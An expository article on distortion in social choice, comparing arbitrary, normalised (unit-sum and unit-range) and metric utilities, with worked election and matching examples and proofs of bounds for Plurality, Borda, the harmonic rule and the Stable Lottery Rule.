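# Metric, normalised and arbitrary utilities in the distortion of voting and matching

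## What does distortion measure, and what has to be assumed about utilities?

Distortion measures how much total welfare a group can lose when it makes a decision from its members' rankings alone. The concept belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, such as the winner of an election or the assignment of pupils to schools. Most procedures for such decisions use ordinal information, meaning that each person only ranks the options. Cardinal information gives a number for how much each person values each option. Two people with identical rankings can have very different numbers, since one may care far more about the outcome than the other.

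People find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on each. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field's first fifteen years, gives this as the main reason for working with rankings. But a rule that receives only rankings cannot distinguish a passionate voter from an indifferent one. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) introduced distortion in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* to measure the effect of this missing information. They had in mind software agents, which, unlike most people, usually have an exact utility for every candidate, information that is lost when they vote by ranking.

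The setting has n agents (the voters) and m alternatives (the candidates). Each agent has a non-negative utility for every alternative and submits a ranking consistent with those utilities, so an agent who ranks a above b has at least as high a utility for a as for b. An agent with equal utilities for two alternatives may rank them in either order. The agents' rankings together form a preference profile, σ. A voting rule f maps each profile to an outcome. A deterministic rule selects one alternative, while a randomised rule outputs a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative. An agent's utility for a lottery is the agent's expected utility. The social welfare SW of an outcome is the sum of all agents' utilities for it.

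With u standing for the whole collection of utilities, the distortion of an outcome x on a profile σ, and then of a rule f, is

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\sigma)=\sup_{u\ \text{consistent with}\ \sigma}\frac{\max_a \mathrm{SW}(a,u)}{\mathrm{SW}(x,u)},\qquad \mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup_{\sigma}\ \mathrm{dist}(f(\sigma),\sigma).$$

The supremum is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. A rule with distortion 3 therefore secures at least a third of the best possible welfare for every profile and all utilities consistent with it. A rule with distortion 1, the lowest possible value, always achieves the best possible welfare. The definition involves no averaging and no probability distribution over utilities.

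Some problems are more naturally described with costs than with utilities. The social cost of an outcome is then the sum of the agents' costs, and the best outcome is the one with the lowest social cost. The ratio is inverted, so the social cost of the chosen outcome is divided by that of the best outcome.

Results in this field often state only how distortion grows with m or n. For large m, O(m²) means the distortion is at most some constant times m², and Ω(m²) means it is at least some constant times m². Θ(m²) means both, so doubling m roughly quadruples the distortion.

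### Which utilities are possible?

The definition takes a supremum over utilities "consistent with σ", so the distortion depends largely on how large that set is. Researchers have mostly worked with four versions of this set.

Arbitrary utilities are any non-negative numbers that agree with the rankings. This is the weakest assumption and it leaves a gap that no ballot of rankings can fill. Multiply one voter's utilities by a million and the voter's ranking stays exactly as it was, so, as Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, points out, rankings alone offer no way to put different voters' utilities on a common scale. (The synonym "unrestricted" needs some care. A few papers describe preferences as unrestricted and then normalise them, meaning only that any ranking may occur.)

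Normalised utilities fix a scale for each agent separately. Under the unit-sum assumption, an agent's utilities for all the alternatives add up to 1. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most widely used normalisation. Under the unit-range assumption, the agent's favourite is worth 1 and everything else lies between 0 and 1. Papers differ on whether the least favourite must be worth exactly 0. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) does not require this, but the main definition in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) does. With only two alternatives, this requirement determines whether there is any distortion at all.

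A normalisation can be read as a factual claim or as a convention. The factual claim is that everybody has about the same amount at stake, which is often doubtful, since many decisions affect some people far more than others. The other reading treats the normalisation as a choice of scale. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent a person's choices among lotteries and remain equally valid after multiplication by a positive constant or the addition of any constant. These utilities have no natural common unit, so one has to choose a representation before adding them across people means anything. On this reading, a unit-sum bound is a guarantee about a measure of welfare that gives every agent the same total weight by stipulation, and it does not establish who actually gains or suffers most.

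The fourth class is metric costs. In *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) modelled voters and alternatives as points in one unknown space, with a voter's cost for an alternative equal to the distance between them. In politics, one axis of the space might run from liberal to conservative. Voters rank alternatives from nearest to farthest. The distances must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y) for any three points, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. The costs need no normalisation, because the shared space puts them on one scale and stretching the whole space doesn't change their ratios.

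*Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (2025) offers a better defence of the metric assumption than treating it as a theory of how people form preferences. A mechanism with low metric distortion must find a near-optimal solution in every metric space at the same time, so nobody needs to know or believe in a particular one. This defence still requires people's costs to fit some metric.

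### One election under every class

Take two alternatives, a and b. Half of the n voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and a deterministic rule must name a winner. The profile is symmetric, so suppose the rule picks a. For each class, the table gives the intensities that make this choice worst. Each pair lists a voter's utility or cost for a, then for b, and ε is a small positive number. For metric costs, a and b are 1 apart. The last column gives the worst-case loss from a coin flip between a and b.

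| Class | Supporters of a | Supporters of b | Total for a | Total for b | Loss if a wins | Loss from a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary utilities | ε, 0 | 0, 1 | εn/2 | n/2 | 1/ε, without limit | approaches 2 |
| Unit-sum utilities | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | n/4 | 3n/4 | 3 | 3/2 |
| Unit-range, favourite worth 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | n/2 | n | 2 | 4/3 |
| Unit-range, least favourite also worth 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | n/2 | n/2 | 1 | 1 |
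| Metric costs | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 3n/4 | n/4 | 3 | 2 |

The rankings are the same in every row. Only the intensities change.

*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2022) gives an example with arbitrary utilities and 100 voters. The 50 supporters of *a* have utility 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, while the 50 supporters of *b* have utility 0 for *a* and 100 for *b*. Total welfare is 50 if *a* wins and 5,000 if *b* wins, so electing *a* gives a hundredth of the possible welfare. Reducing the utility that *a*'s supporters have for *a* can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The example shows that no deterministic rule has finite distortion when utilities are arbitrary.

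Unit-sum utilities limit the loss to a factor of 3. Each voter's utilities sum to 1, so even an indifferent supporter of *a* has utility 1/2 for each alternative. The welfare of *a* is therefore at least n/4. Since the welfares of *a* and *b* add up to n, the welfare of *b* is at most 3n/4. Under the unit-range assumption, an indifferent supporter of *a* has utility 1 for both alternatives, and the loss is at most a factor of 2. If the least favourite must also have utility 0, every voter has utility 1 for one alternative and 0 for the other, so the rankings fully determine the utilities.

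In the metric case, a's supporters stand halfway between the two alternatives and b's supporters stand exactly at b. To see that nothing worse is possible, pair each supporter i of a with a supporter j of b. Since i prefers a, d(i, a) ≤ d(i, b). By the triangle inequality, j's cost for a is at most d(j, b) + d(a, b), and the distance between a and b is at most d(i, a) + d(i, b), which is at most 2d(i, b). The pair's cost under a is therefore at most 3d(i, b) + d(j, b), no more than three times its cost under b. Summing over pairs gives 3 for the whole election. (The best deterministic rules keep to 3 in every metric election, however many alternatives there are.)

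The classes differ mainly in how much the near-indifferent voters affect the total. With arbitrary utilities, these voters can have utilities close to zero, leaving a with almost no welfare. With unit-sum utilities, they each contribute about 1/2 to a's welfare. With metric costs, a voter equally far from a and b must be at least half the distance between a and b from each of them, and so has a cost even when b wins. This keeps the lowest possible cost well above zero.

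Unit-sum utilities and metric costs both give 3, but this is a coincidence of having two alternatives. Subtracting each unit-sum utility in the table from 1 gives the row of metric costs. Even so, the two objectives are not interchangeable, as Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025) point out for costs of this form in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*. The same alternative maximises welfare and minimises cost, but a worse outcome falls short of it by a different ratio under each objective. The coin flip, for example, loses a factor of 3/2 in welfare and a factor of 2 in cost.

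The coincidence does not hold with three alternatives, because an indifferent voter then has unit-sum utility of only 1/3 for each. Shah (2022), in *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, considers three voters with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and a ≻ c ≻ b. Suppose the two voters who rank a first are indifferent among all three alternatives, while the other voter has utility 1 for b and 0 for the rest. Then b has welfare 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 = 5/3 and a has 2/3, so choosing a loses a factor of 5/2. No other single winner has lower distortion on this profile, but a lottery can. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues calculate that choosing a with probability about 0.59 and b with probability about 0.41 lowers the distortion to about 1.54.

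Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues proved that, for unit-sum utilities, the worst case can be found without searching the infinitely many possible utility functions, by considering only agents who divide their total of 1 equally among their top r alternatives, for some r, and have no utility for the rest. This works because every unit-sum utility function consistent with a ranking of m alternatives is a weighted average of these m simple ones. Once a candidate value for the ratio is fixed, finding the worst case means maximising a linear expression for each agent separately, and a linear expression always reaches its maximum at one of the simple functions. With two alternatives, the simple functions are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), the utilities of the two kinds of voter in the unit-sum row of the table.

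### One-sided matching

In an election everyone gets the same outcome, whereas in one-sided matching a mechanism gives each of n agents exactly one of n items. Only the agents have preferences, and they care only about the item they get. *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences* (Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2023) gives the examples of matching cars to parking spots and patients to doctors. If a doctor can take several patients, the model includes several copies of that doctor.

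Some research on matching seeks the highest total value, which is the sum of the agents' utilities for the items they receive. This work usually normalises the utilities to unit-sum or unit-range. Other research places agents and items in an unknown metric space and seeks the lowest total distance between agents and their items. The definition of distortion carries over to both objectives, with matchings in place of alternatives. An ordinal mechanism uses only the agents' rankings of the items, whereas a cardinal mechanism may also use the numerical utilities or distances. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use the inverse ratio, dividing the mechanism's welfare by the best possible welfare, so a ratio of 1/3 in their terms is a distortion of 3.

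In the smallest interesting case, two agents both prefer item x to item y. There are two possible matchings, and each agent prefers the one that gives them x, so the problem is the same as the two-group election. If the mechanism gives x to agent 1, the worst case is that agent 1 is almost indifferent and agent 2 values x much more than y. With arbitrary utilities, the loss has no limit. With unit-sum utilities, agent 1 values each item at 1/2 and agent 2 values x at 1 and y at 0, so the mechanism achieves a total of 1/2 when 3/2 was possible. In a metric space with x and y at distance 1, agent 1 is midway between the items and agent 2 is at x, so the total distance is 3/2, and swapping the items would reduce it to 1/2.

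## What can rankings guarantee when utilities are arbitrary?

With arbitrary utilities, a deterministic rule can guarantee a positive share of the best possible welfare only if all voters have the same favourite. In any other election, whichever alternative x wins, at least one voter has a different favourite. Suppose this voter has utility 1 for that favourite and 0 for everything else, while all other voters have utility 0 for every alternative. These utilities are consistent with the rankings, because a voter can rank alternatives of equal utility in any order. Then x has welfare 0, while the voter's favourite has welfare 1.

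The ratio here is 1 divided by 0. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) defines a positive number over zero as infinite distortion and zero over zero as 1. The argument does not depend on this convention, because replacing each 0 with a tiny utility ε gives a finite ratio that grows without limit as ε shrinks.

Distortion can therefore be infinite however large the majority is, not just when the election is evenly split. Ge and colleagues describe an election in which all voters but one prefer the first candidate, and the last voter's utility for the second is large enough to outweigh everyone else's. A rule that elects the favourite of 99% of voters has infinite distortion, as does a rule that ignores the ballots and always elects the same candidate. Distortion under arbitrary utilities thus gives no reason to prefer one deterministic voting rule to another,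 and the same is true of deterministic matching mechanisms.

Large differences in stakes also occur in real decisions. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, discuss a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings to provide more affordable housing. In their illustration, 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who have utility 100 if the proposal is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. The other 90% are homeowners, who have utility 0 if it is accepted and 1 if it is rejected. For every hundred residents, acceptance is worth 1,000 and rejection 90, so a majority vote, which rejects the proposal, loses a factor of about 11. If the renters' utility were 1,000, the factor would be about 111. The loss is unbounded only if the renters' stakes can grow without limit, but a minority with much more at stake than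 the majority is enough to make it large.

### What a lottery can guarantee

The uniform lottery chooses each of the m alternatives with probability 1/m, whatever the ballots say. It chooses the best alternative, a\*, with probability 1/m, and no other alternative has negative welfare, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}]=\frac{1}{m}\sum_a \mathrm{SW}(a)\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{SW}(a^*)}{m}.$$

Choosing one of the m alternatives uniformly at random has distortion at most m for all possible utilities, because it selects the best alternative with probability 1/m. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, write that rankings alone cannot give any bounded distortion without modelling assumptions. This is true of deterministic rules but too strong for lotteries, since the bound of m is finite for any fixed number of alternatives.

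Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that no randomised rule has distortion below the order of m. If every alternative is some voter's favourite, the rule must choose at least one alternative with probability p of at most 1/m, because the m probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a voter who ranks that alternative first has utility 1 for it and 0 for the others, and all other voters have utility 0 for every alternative. The best possible welfare is 1 and the rule's expected welfare is p, so the distortion is 1/p, which is at least m. With at least m voters, m is therefore the lowest possible worst-case distortion, and the uniform lottery achieves it.

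Suppose five voters have favourites a, b, c, d and e respectively, and a rule elects these alternatives with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The voter who ranks e first might have utility 1,000,000 for it, while the others have utility 1 for their own favourites and all remaining utilities are 0. Electing e would give a welfare of 1,000,000. The rule's expected welfare is 0.10 × 1,000,000 + 0.90 × 1 = 100,000.9, so it loses a factor of almost 10. The uniform lottery has an expected welfare of 200,000.8 and loses a factor of almost 5. Giving e a higher probability would not solve the problem, because any non-uniform lottery gives some alternative a probability below 1/5, and the voter with the very large utility could be the one who ranks that alternative first.

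The same argument applies with a million voters, where 999,996 rank a first and b, c, d and e are each ranked first by one voter. The uniform lottery is still the only one with distortion 5, so the rule with the best guarantee elects a with probability only 1/5.

The best guarantee for any single profile depends only on how many different favourites the voters have. Call the set of these favourites T and their number k. The argument above shows that every lottery has distortion at least k, since some member of T has a probability of at most 1/k. A lottery that chooses uniformly from T achieves exactly k. To see why, note that no voter values a\* more than their own favourite, top(i), and that every favourite belongs to T. Therefore

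$$\mathrm{SW}(a^*)\ \le\ \sum_i u_i(\mathrm{top}(i))\ \le\ \sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{SW}(t)\ =\ k\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SW}].$$

The ballots are therefore useful only for showing which alternatives nobody ranks first, since the rule can safely exclude those. Knowing how many voters rank an alternative first, or how they order the rest, does not improve the guarantee. When there are fewer voters than alternatives, at least one alternative is nobody's favourite, so a lottery over the voters' favourites has a better guarantee than the uniform lottery. This is why Ge and colleagues call uniform choice the best randomised rule only "when there are many voters".

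Ebadian and colleagues call worst-case distortion over all utilities "degenerate" for this reason, and conclude that rankings provide no significant information about total welfare without some restriction on utilities. When utilities are unrestricted, a rule that uses every ballot has no better worst-case distortion than one that ignores the ballots.

### Unknown scale and unknown shape

A voter's utilities combine two things that a ranking does not reveal. Write voter i's utility for an alternative a as

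$$u_i(a)=s_i\,v_i(a),\qquad \sum_a v_i(a)=1.$$

The number s_i is voter i's total utility, or scale, and v_i is the shape of the voter's preferences, meaning how that total is divided among the alternatives. The welfare of an alternative a is the sum of s_i v_i(a) over all voters, so s_i acts as a weight on voter i's preferences. The voter's ranking limits the possible shapes but not the scale.

Unknown scale alone is enough to prove the lower bound of m. In the election with five voters, everyone's utilities have the same shape, with all the utility on their favourite. Even with this information, a rule could not identify which voter had the stakes of 1,000,000, so no lottery could guarantee more than a fifth of the best possible welfare.

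Not knowing the shape of voters' utilities causes a loss even when all scales are equal, as in the evenly split election with unit-sum utilities, and the loss grows with the number of alternatives. In a version by Boutilier and colleagues with m alternatives, half of the n voters support the winner a but are indifferent, with utility 1/m for each alternative. The other half have utility 1 for b and 0 for the rest. The welfare of a is n/(2m) and that of b is n/2 + n/(2m), so the loss is a factor of m + 1. Rescaling utilities to the same total cannot prevent this, because the rankings still do not show which voters are nearly indifferent.

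Flanigan and colleagues proved that if a rule counts each vote in proportion to the voter's total utility, its distortion with arbitrary utilities is the same as its distortion with unit-sum utilities and equal votes. This holds because a voter with a total utility of 3 contributes as much to welfare as three voters with the same ranking and relative utilities but a total of 1 each. Besides the rankings, the rule would need information about scale, for example from the value queries in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), which require no normalisation.

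Whether two voters' utilities are on the same scale depends on how scale is measured. With three alternatives, a voter with utilities (1, 1, 0) has twice the total of a voter with utilities (1, 0, 0), but both have the same maximum. Unit-sum normalisation would halve the first voter's utilities, whereas unit-range normalisation would leave them unchanged.

Unknown scale does much less harm if a voter's stakes are unrelated to the voter's ranking. Boutilier and colleagues also studied average welfare without normalising utilities, assuming that each voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which treats all alternatives alike. The rule with the highest expected welfare then gives an alternative points for its position on each ballot, and kth place earns the expected utility of a voter's kth choice. If there are five alternatives and every utility is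 equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, these expected utilities are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. They are evenly spaced, so the best rule is the Borda count, in which each step up a ballot is worth one more point.

Some voters have higher stakes than others in this model too, but they are equally likely to have any ranking, so a voter's ranking doesn't indicate how high their stakes are. The housing example violates this assumption because the people with the highest stakes all want the same outcome. The pessimistic conclusion about rankings therefore concerns guarantees that must hold even when stakes and preferences are correlated. If they are independent, rankings can be very informative about expected welfare.

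### Arbitrary costs and unit-sum costs

With arbitrary costs, even randomised rules have infinite distortion. If the voters do not all have the same favourite, any lottery over the alternatives gives at least one voter's favourite, t, a probability below 1. Suppose this voter has cost 0 for t and cost 1 for everything else, while all other voters have cost 0 for every alternative. The social cost of t is 0, but the lottery's expected cost is positive because it sometimes chooses another alternative, so the ratio is infinite. If the zeros are replaced with small enough positive costs, the ratio is finite but can be made arbitrarily large.

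Lotteries are useful for utilities because choosing the best alternative with probability p guarantees at least a fraction p of the best possible welfare. A probability of 0.99 guarantees at least 99%, however bad the other alternatives are. With costs, the remaining 1% chance can account for most of the expected cost. If the best alternative costs 1 and the others cost 1,000,000, the expected cost is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,001 times the lowest possible cost.

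Normalising the costs does not solve this problem. Suppose each voter's costs must add up to 1 and the voters form two equal groups with the following rankings and costs.

| Ranking | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total for n voters | n/4 | 0 | 3n/4 |

Alternative b has total cost 0, so a lottery has infinite distortion unless it chooses b with certainty. The same rankings also fit the reverse case, in which voters who rank a first have costs of 0 for a and 1/2 for each of b and c, while those who rank b first have costs of 0 for a and b and 1 for c. Here a has total cost 0 and b has total cost n/4, so a lottery has infinite distortion unless it chooses a with certainty. No lottery can choose both a and b with certainty, so every lottery has infinite distortion in at least one of the two cases.

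If a and b were the only alternatives, voters indifferent between them would have a cost of 1/2 for each, and the loss would stay finite. Once c is added, these voters can have their entire cost on c, even though everyone ranks c last.

Unit-sum utilities ensure that each voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m, which helps a rule secure some welfare. A finite bound on distortion with costs requires a positive lower limit on the cost of the best alternative. Unit-sum costs don't provide one, because they only ensure that each voter's least favourite alternative costs at least 1/m. Rescaling each voter's costs to run from 0 to 1 doesn't provide one either, since the second group's cost for c can rise from 1/2 to 1 while the cost of b stays at zero.

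This example is impossible with metric costs. A voter in the first group has distance 0 to both a and b, so by the triangle inequality the distance between a and b is also 0. A voter in the second group has distance 0 to b and must also have distance 0 to a, which contradicts the cost of 1/2 in the table.

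## What does normalising utilities change in voting?

Normalising utilities lets deterministic rules guarantee finite distortion. Under the unit-sum assumption, a voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them, so electing an alternative that many voters rank first guarantees some welfare, whatever the other utilities are. The simplest rule of this kind is Plurality, which elects the alternative that the most voters rank first.

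Anshelevich and colleagues give a short proof that Plurality has distortion at most m². The n voters have at most m different favourites, so at least n/m of them rank the winner first. Each of these voters has utility at least 1/m for the winner, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No alternative can have welfare above n, so the distortion is at most m². If there are fewer voters than alternatives, a single first place can be enough to win, and the same reasoning gives a bound of nm. Ge and colleagues therefore write the bound as order min(n, m)·m.

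An exact formula comes from Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, who study the election of committees as well as single winners. Let F(w) be the number of voters who rank the winner w first, and let rankᵢ(x) be the position of x on voter i's ballot. For a single winner, the formula is

$$\mathrm{dist}(w,\sigma)=1+\frac{m}{F(w)}\,\max_{x\neq w}\ \sum_{i:\,x\succ_i w}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(x)}.$$

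In the worst case, voters who rank w first have utility 1/m for every alternative. Voters who prefer x to w divide their utility equally among the alternatives from their favourite down to x, so x gets 1/rankᵢ(x) and w gets 0. The remaining voters put all their utility on their favourite, which is neither w nor x.

The formula also gives Plurality's exact distortion. A rival x can have at most F(w) first places, and at best it comes second on the other ballots that favour it over w, so the sum is at most F(w) + (n − 2F(w))/2 = n/2. Since F(w) is at least n/m, the distortion is at most 1 + m²/2. An election reaches this value if every alternative has n/m first places, x comes second whenever neither w nor x comes first, and the tie-break favours w. Plurality's distortion is therefore 3 for two alternatives, 5.5 for three and 51 for ten.

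When m is large, no deterministic rule can improve on plurality's distortion by more than a factor of about 2. The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues proves this with an election in which m − 2 alternatives share the first places equally, while each of the other two comes second on half the ballots. Take ten alternatives and 800 voters. Eight alternatives have 100 first places each, and x and y each have 400 second places. A rule that elects x or y has infinite distortion, because every voter might have utility only for their favourite. Suppose the rule instead elects w, one of the eight, and that w's supporters all rank y second. If those 100 voters are indifferent, w has welfare 100 × 0.1 = 10. The 400 voters who rank x second may have utility 1/2 for each of their top two, so x has welfare 200 + 10 = 210. This is 21 times w's welfare, and in general the ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/4.

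These factors are large partly because the winner may have very little welfare. In the example, electing w instead of x divides welfare by 21 but lowers it by only 200 units, or 0.25 per voter. Caragiannis and colleagues call this difference regret and prove that a deterministic rule can always keep it to at most 1/2 per voter. In their experiments on synthetic and real ballots, the rule that minimises worst-case regret did better on average than the rule that minimises worst-case distortion, even when both were scored by distortion.

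### Why Borda still has infinite distortion

Normalisation bounds the distortion only if some voters rank the winner first. Suppose n voters are split into three equal groups with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a and d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c. Under the Borda count, b wins with 2 points from every voter, while each other alternative averages 4/3 points per voter. But if each voter has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest, b has welfare 0 and each of the others has n/3. These utilities are both unit-sum and unit-range, so Borda has infinite distortion under either assumption.

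In the same election, b beats every other alternative two to one in a head-to-head vote. Any rule that always elects such an alternative, as many theorists recommend, therefore also has infinite distortion. One example is Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most head-to-head victories.

Worst-case distortion thus favours Plurality, although Plurality ignores everything below first place. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), however, shows that Plurality does much worse than Borda and Copeland if voters rank alternatives partly at random but tend to rank an alternative higher the more they value it. Borda's infinite distortion depends on voters consistently ranking second an alternative that is worth nothing to them.

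### Randomised rules

The uniform lottery has distortion m, far below the order m² of deterministic rules. Under unit-sum utilities its expected welfare is always n/m, so its distortion reaches m when all voters have utility 1 for the same alternative. A rule that uses the ballots can do better in this case, but Boutilier and colleagues proved that no randomised rule can guarantee distortion below order √m.

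To see why, divide the voters into √m equal groups with different favourites. Any lottery picks at least one of these favourites, x, with probability at most 1/√m. Suppose the n/√m supporters of x have utility 1 for x, while all other voters have utility 1/m for every alternative. The welfare of x is then at least n/√m. The lottery gives x's supporters a total expected utility of at most n/m, because it picks x with probability at most 1/√m, and it gives the other voters at most n/m as well. The welfare of x is therefore at least √m/2 times the lottery's expected welfare, which is a factor of 5 for 100 alternatives.

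The harmonic rule, also due to Boutilier and colleagues, comes close to this limit. With probability 1/2 it chooses uniformly from all the alternatives. Otherwise it chooses each alternative with probability proportional to its harmonic score h(a), in which kth place on a ballot earns 1/k points. The probability of electing a is

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{2m}+\frac{h(a)}{2nH_m},\qquad H_m=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m.$$

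With unit-sum utilities, a voter's kth choice is worth at most 1/k, because the k − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much. The welfare of an alternative is therefore at most its harmonic score. Let a\* be the best alternative. If h(a\*) is at least n√(H_m/m), the rule elects a\* with probability at least 1/(2√(mH_m)), so its expected welfare is within a factor of 2√(mH_m) of the best. If h(a\*) is lower, the welfare of a\* is also below n√(H_m/m), and the uniform half of the rule contributes n/(2m) to expected welfare, so the same factor holds. Since H_m grows like the logarithm of m, the distortion is at most of order √(m log m).

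### The Stable Lottery Rule

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor with the Stable Lottery Rule, which begins by choosing a committee, a set of k alternatives. For a committee X and an alternative a, let V(a, X) be the number of voters who prefer a to every member of X. If each of the k seats represents n/k voters, then n/k voters who all prefer a to every member have a claim to a seat for a. A committee is stable if V(a, X) is below n/k for every alternative a outside it.

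Some elections have no stable committee, but Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that there is always a stable lottery, which chooses the committee at random so that the expected value of V(a, X) is below n/k for every a. The proof uses a game in which a player chooses a committee X and an opponent chooses an alternative a to make V(a, X) large. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to show that the player can keep the expected V(a, X) below n/k against any lottery the opponent might use. To do this, the player draws k alternatives independently from the opponent's lottery, adding arbitrary ones if some are repeated. The opponent's alternative and the player's k draws all come from the same lottery, so by symmetry a voter strictly prefers the opponent's alternative to all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). Adding this up over all n voters gives an expected V(a, X) of at most n/(k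 + 1), which is below n/k.

The Stable Lottery Rule uses committees of size k = √m. With probability 1/2 it draws a committee from a stable lottery and elects one of its members at random, and with probability 1/2 it elects any alternative uniformly at random. The proof that it loses at most a factor of 2√m begins by comparing a committee with the best alternative a\*. Write SW(X) for the sum of the welfares of X's members. For every committee X,

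$$\mathrm{SW}(X)\ \ge\ \mathrm{SW}(a^*)-V(a^*,X).$$

This holds because all but V(a\*, X) voters value some member of the committee X at least as much as a\*. Those V(a\*, X) voters prefer a\* to every member of X and may get no utility from the committee, but each contributes at most 1 to the welfare of a\*.

Now take the average over the committees in the stable lottery. The expected number of complaining voters is below n/√m, so the expected SW(X) is at least SW(a\*) − n/√m. Electing a random member of a committee with √m members achieves a fraction 1/√m of SW(X). The committee half of the rule therefore has expected welfare

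$$W_1\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\mathrm{SW}(a^*)-\frac{n}{\sqrt m}\right)=\frac{\mathrm{SW}(a^*)}{\sqrt m}-\frac nm.$$

The uniform half has expected welfare W₂ of at least n/m, because each voter's utilities add up to at least 1. This exactly makes up for the n/m subtracted above, so that

$$\frac{W_1+W_2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{SW}(a^*)}{2\sqrt m}.$$

With 100 alternatives, the rule uses committees of ten and loses at most a factor of 20. Because the lower bound is √m/2, no rule can improve on the worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of 4.

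The proof uses normalisation only to ensure that no voter has utility above 1 for any alternative and that each voter's utilities total at least 1. A single voter with a utility of 1,000,000 would break the comparison between a\* and the committee, since that voter's complaint would represent a utility loss far greater than 1. Unit-sum and unit-range utilities both meet these conditions, so the bound of 2√m holds for either.

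### Unit-sum and unit-range utilities compared

For other rules, the choice of normalisation makes a large difference. The table gives the order of growth of the distortion for large m.

| Rule | Unit-sum | Unit-range |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | infinite | infinite |
| Plurality, the best deterministic rule | m² | m |
| Harmonic rule | √(m log m) | m^(2/3) (log m)^(1/3) |
| Best truthful randomised rule | √(m log m) | m^(2/3) |
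| Stable Lottery Rule, the best randomised rule | √m | √m |

Plurality does better under unit-range than under unit-sum because an indifferent voter has utility 1 for each alternative instead of 1/m. The winner has at least n/m supporters, who each contribute 1 under unit-range, so its welfare is at least n/m and the loss is at most a factor of m.

A circular profile shows that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below m, the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, three voters may rank them a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. If a wins, the voter who ranks a first may have utility 1 for every alternative, while the other two have utility 1 for each alternative down to c and 0 for the rest. Then a has welfare 1 and c has welfare 3. By symmetry, the same loss is possible if b or c wins, and the example extends to m voters and m alternatives. Flanigan and colleagues obtain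 the same optimal distortion, m, without normalising utilities, by weighting each vote by the voter's maximum utility. Weighting by total utility likewise gives the same distortion as normalising total utility.

The harmonic rule gets worse under unit-range because a voter's fifth choice may be worth 1, whereas under unit-sum it is worth at most 1/5. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives and a fifth of the n voters rank a\* fifth, with utility 1 for each of their top five. The others rank a\* last and have utility 1 for their favourite only. If the remaining alternatives share the other positions evenly, a\* has welfare n/5 and each of the others has about 0.0016n. The harmonic rule elects a\* with a probability of only 0.3%, so its expected welfare is about 1/89 of the optimum. With this many alternatives, the Stable Lottery Rule always achieves at least 1/(2√1000) of the optimum, or about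 1/63.

Showing that √m is also the limit for lotteries under unit-range requires a different example, because indifferent voters now have utility 1 whichever alternative wins. A small version of the election used by Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues has 100 voters and 110 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and each of ten groups of ten voters shares a different second choice. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten second choices a probability of at most 1/10. The voters who share that second choice may have utility 1 for each of their top two alternatives, while all other voters have utility only for their favourite. The shared second choice then has welfare 10 and no other alternative has more than 1, so the lottery's expected welfare is at most 1.9.

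The harmonic rule is truthful, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. It is equivalent to drawing one ballot at random and choosing a position on it, with lower positions less likely, so a voter who moves an alternative above its true position can make it more likely to win only at the expense of alternatives they prefer. Bhaskar and colleagues proved in 2018 that no truthful rule has distortion below order √(m log m) under unit-sum utilities, a bound the harmonic rule achieves. Under unit-range utilities, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved in *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) that truthful rules based on rankings have distortion of at least order m^(2/3). A rule that Lee proposed in 2019 matches this bound. Half the time it elects an alternative uniformly at random, and otherwise it draws a ballot at random and picks uniformly from its top m^(1/3) positions.

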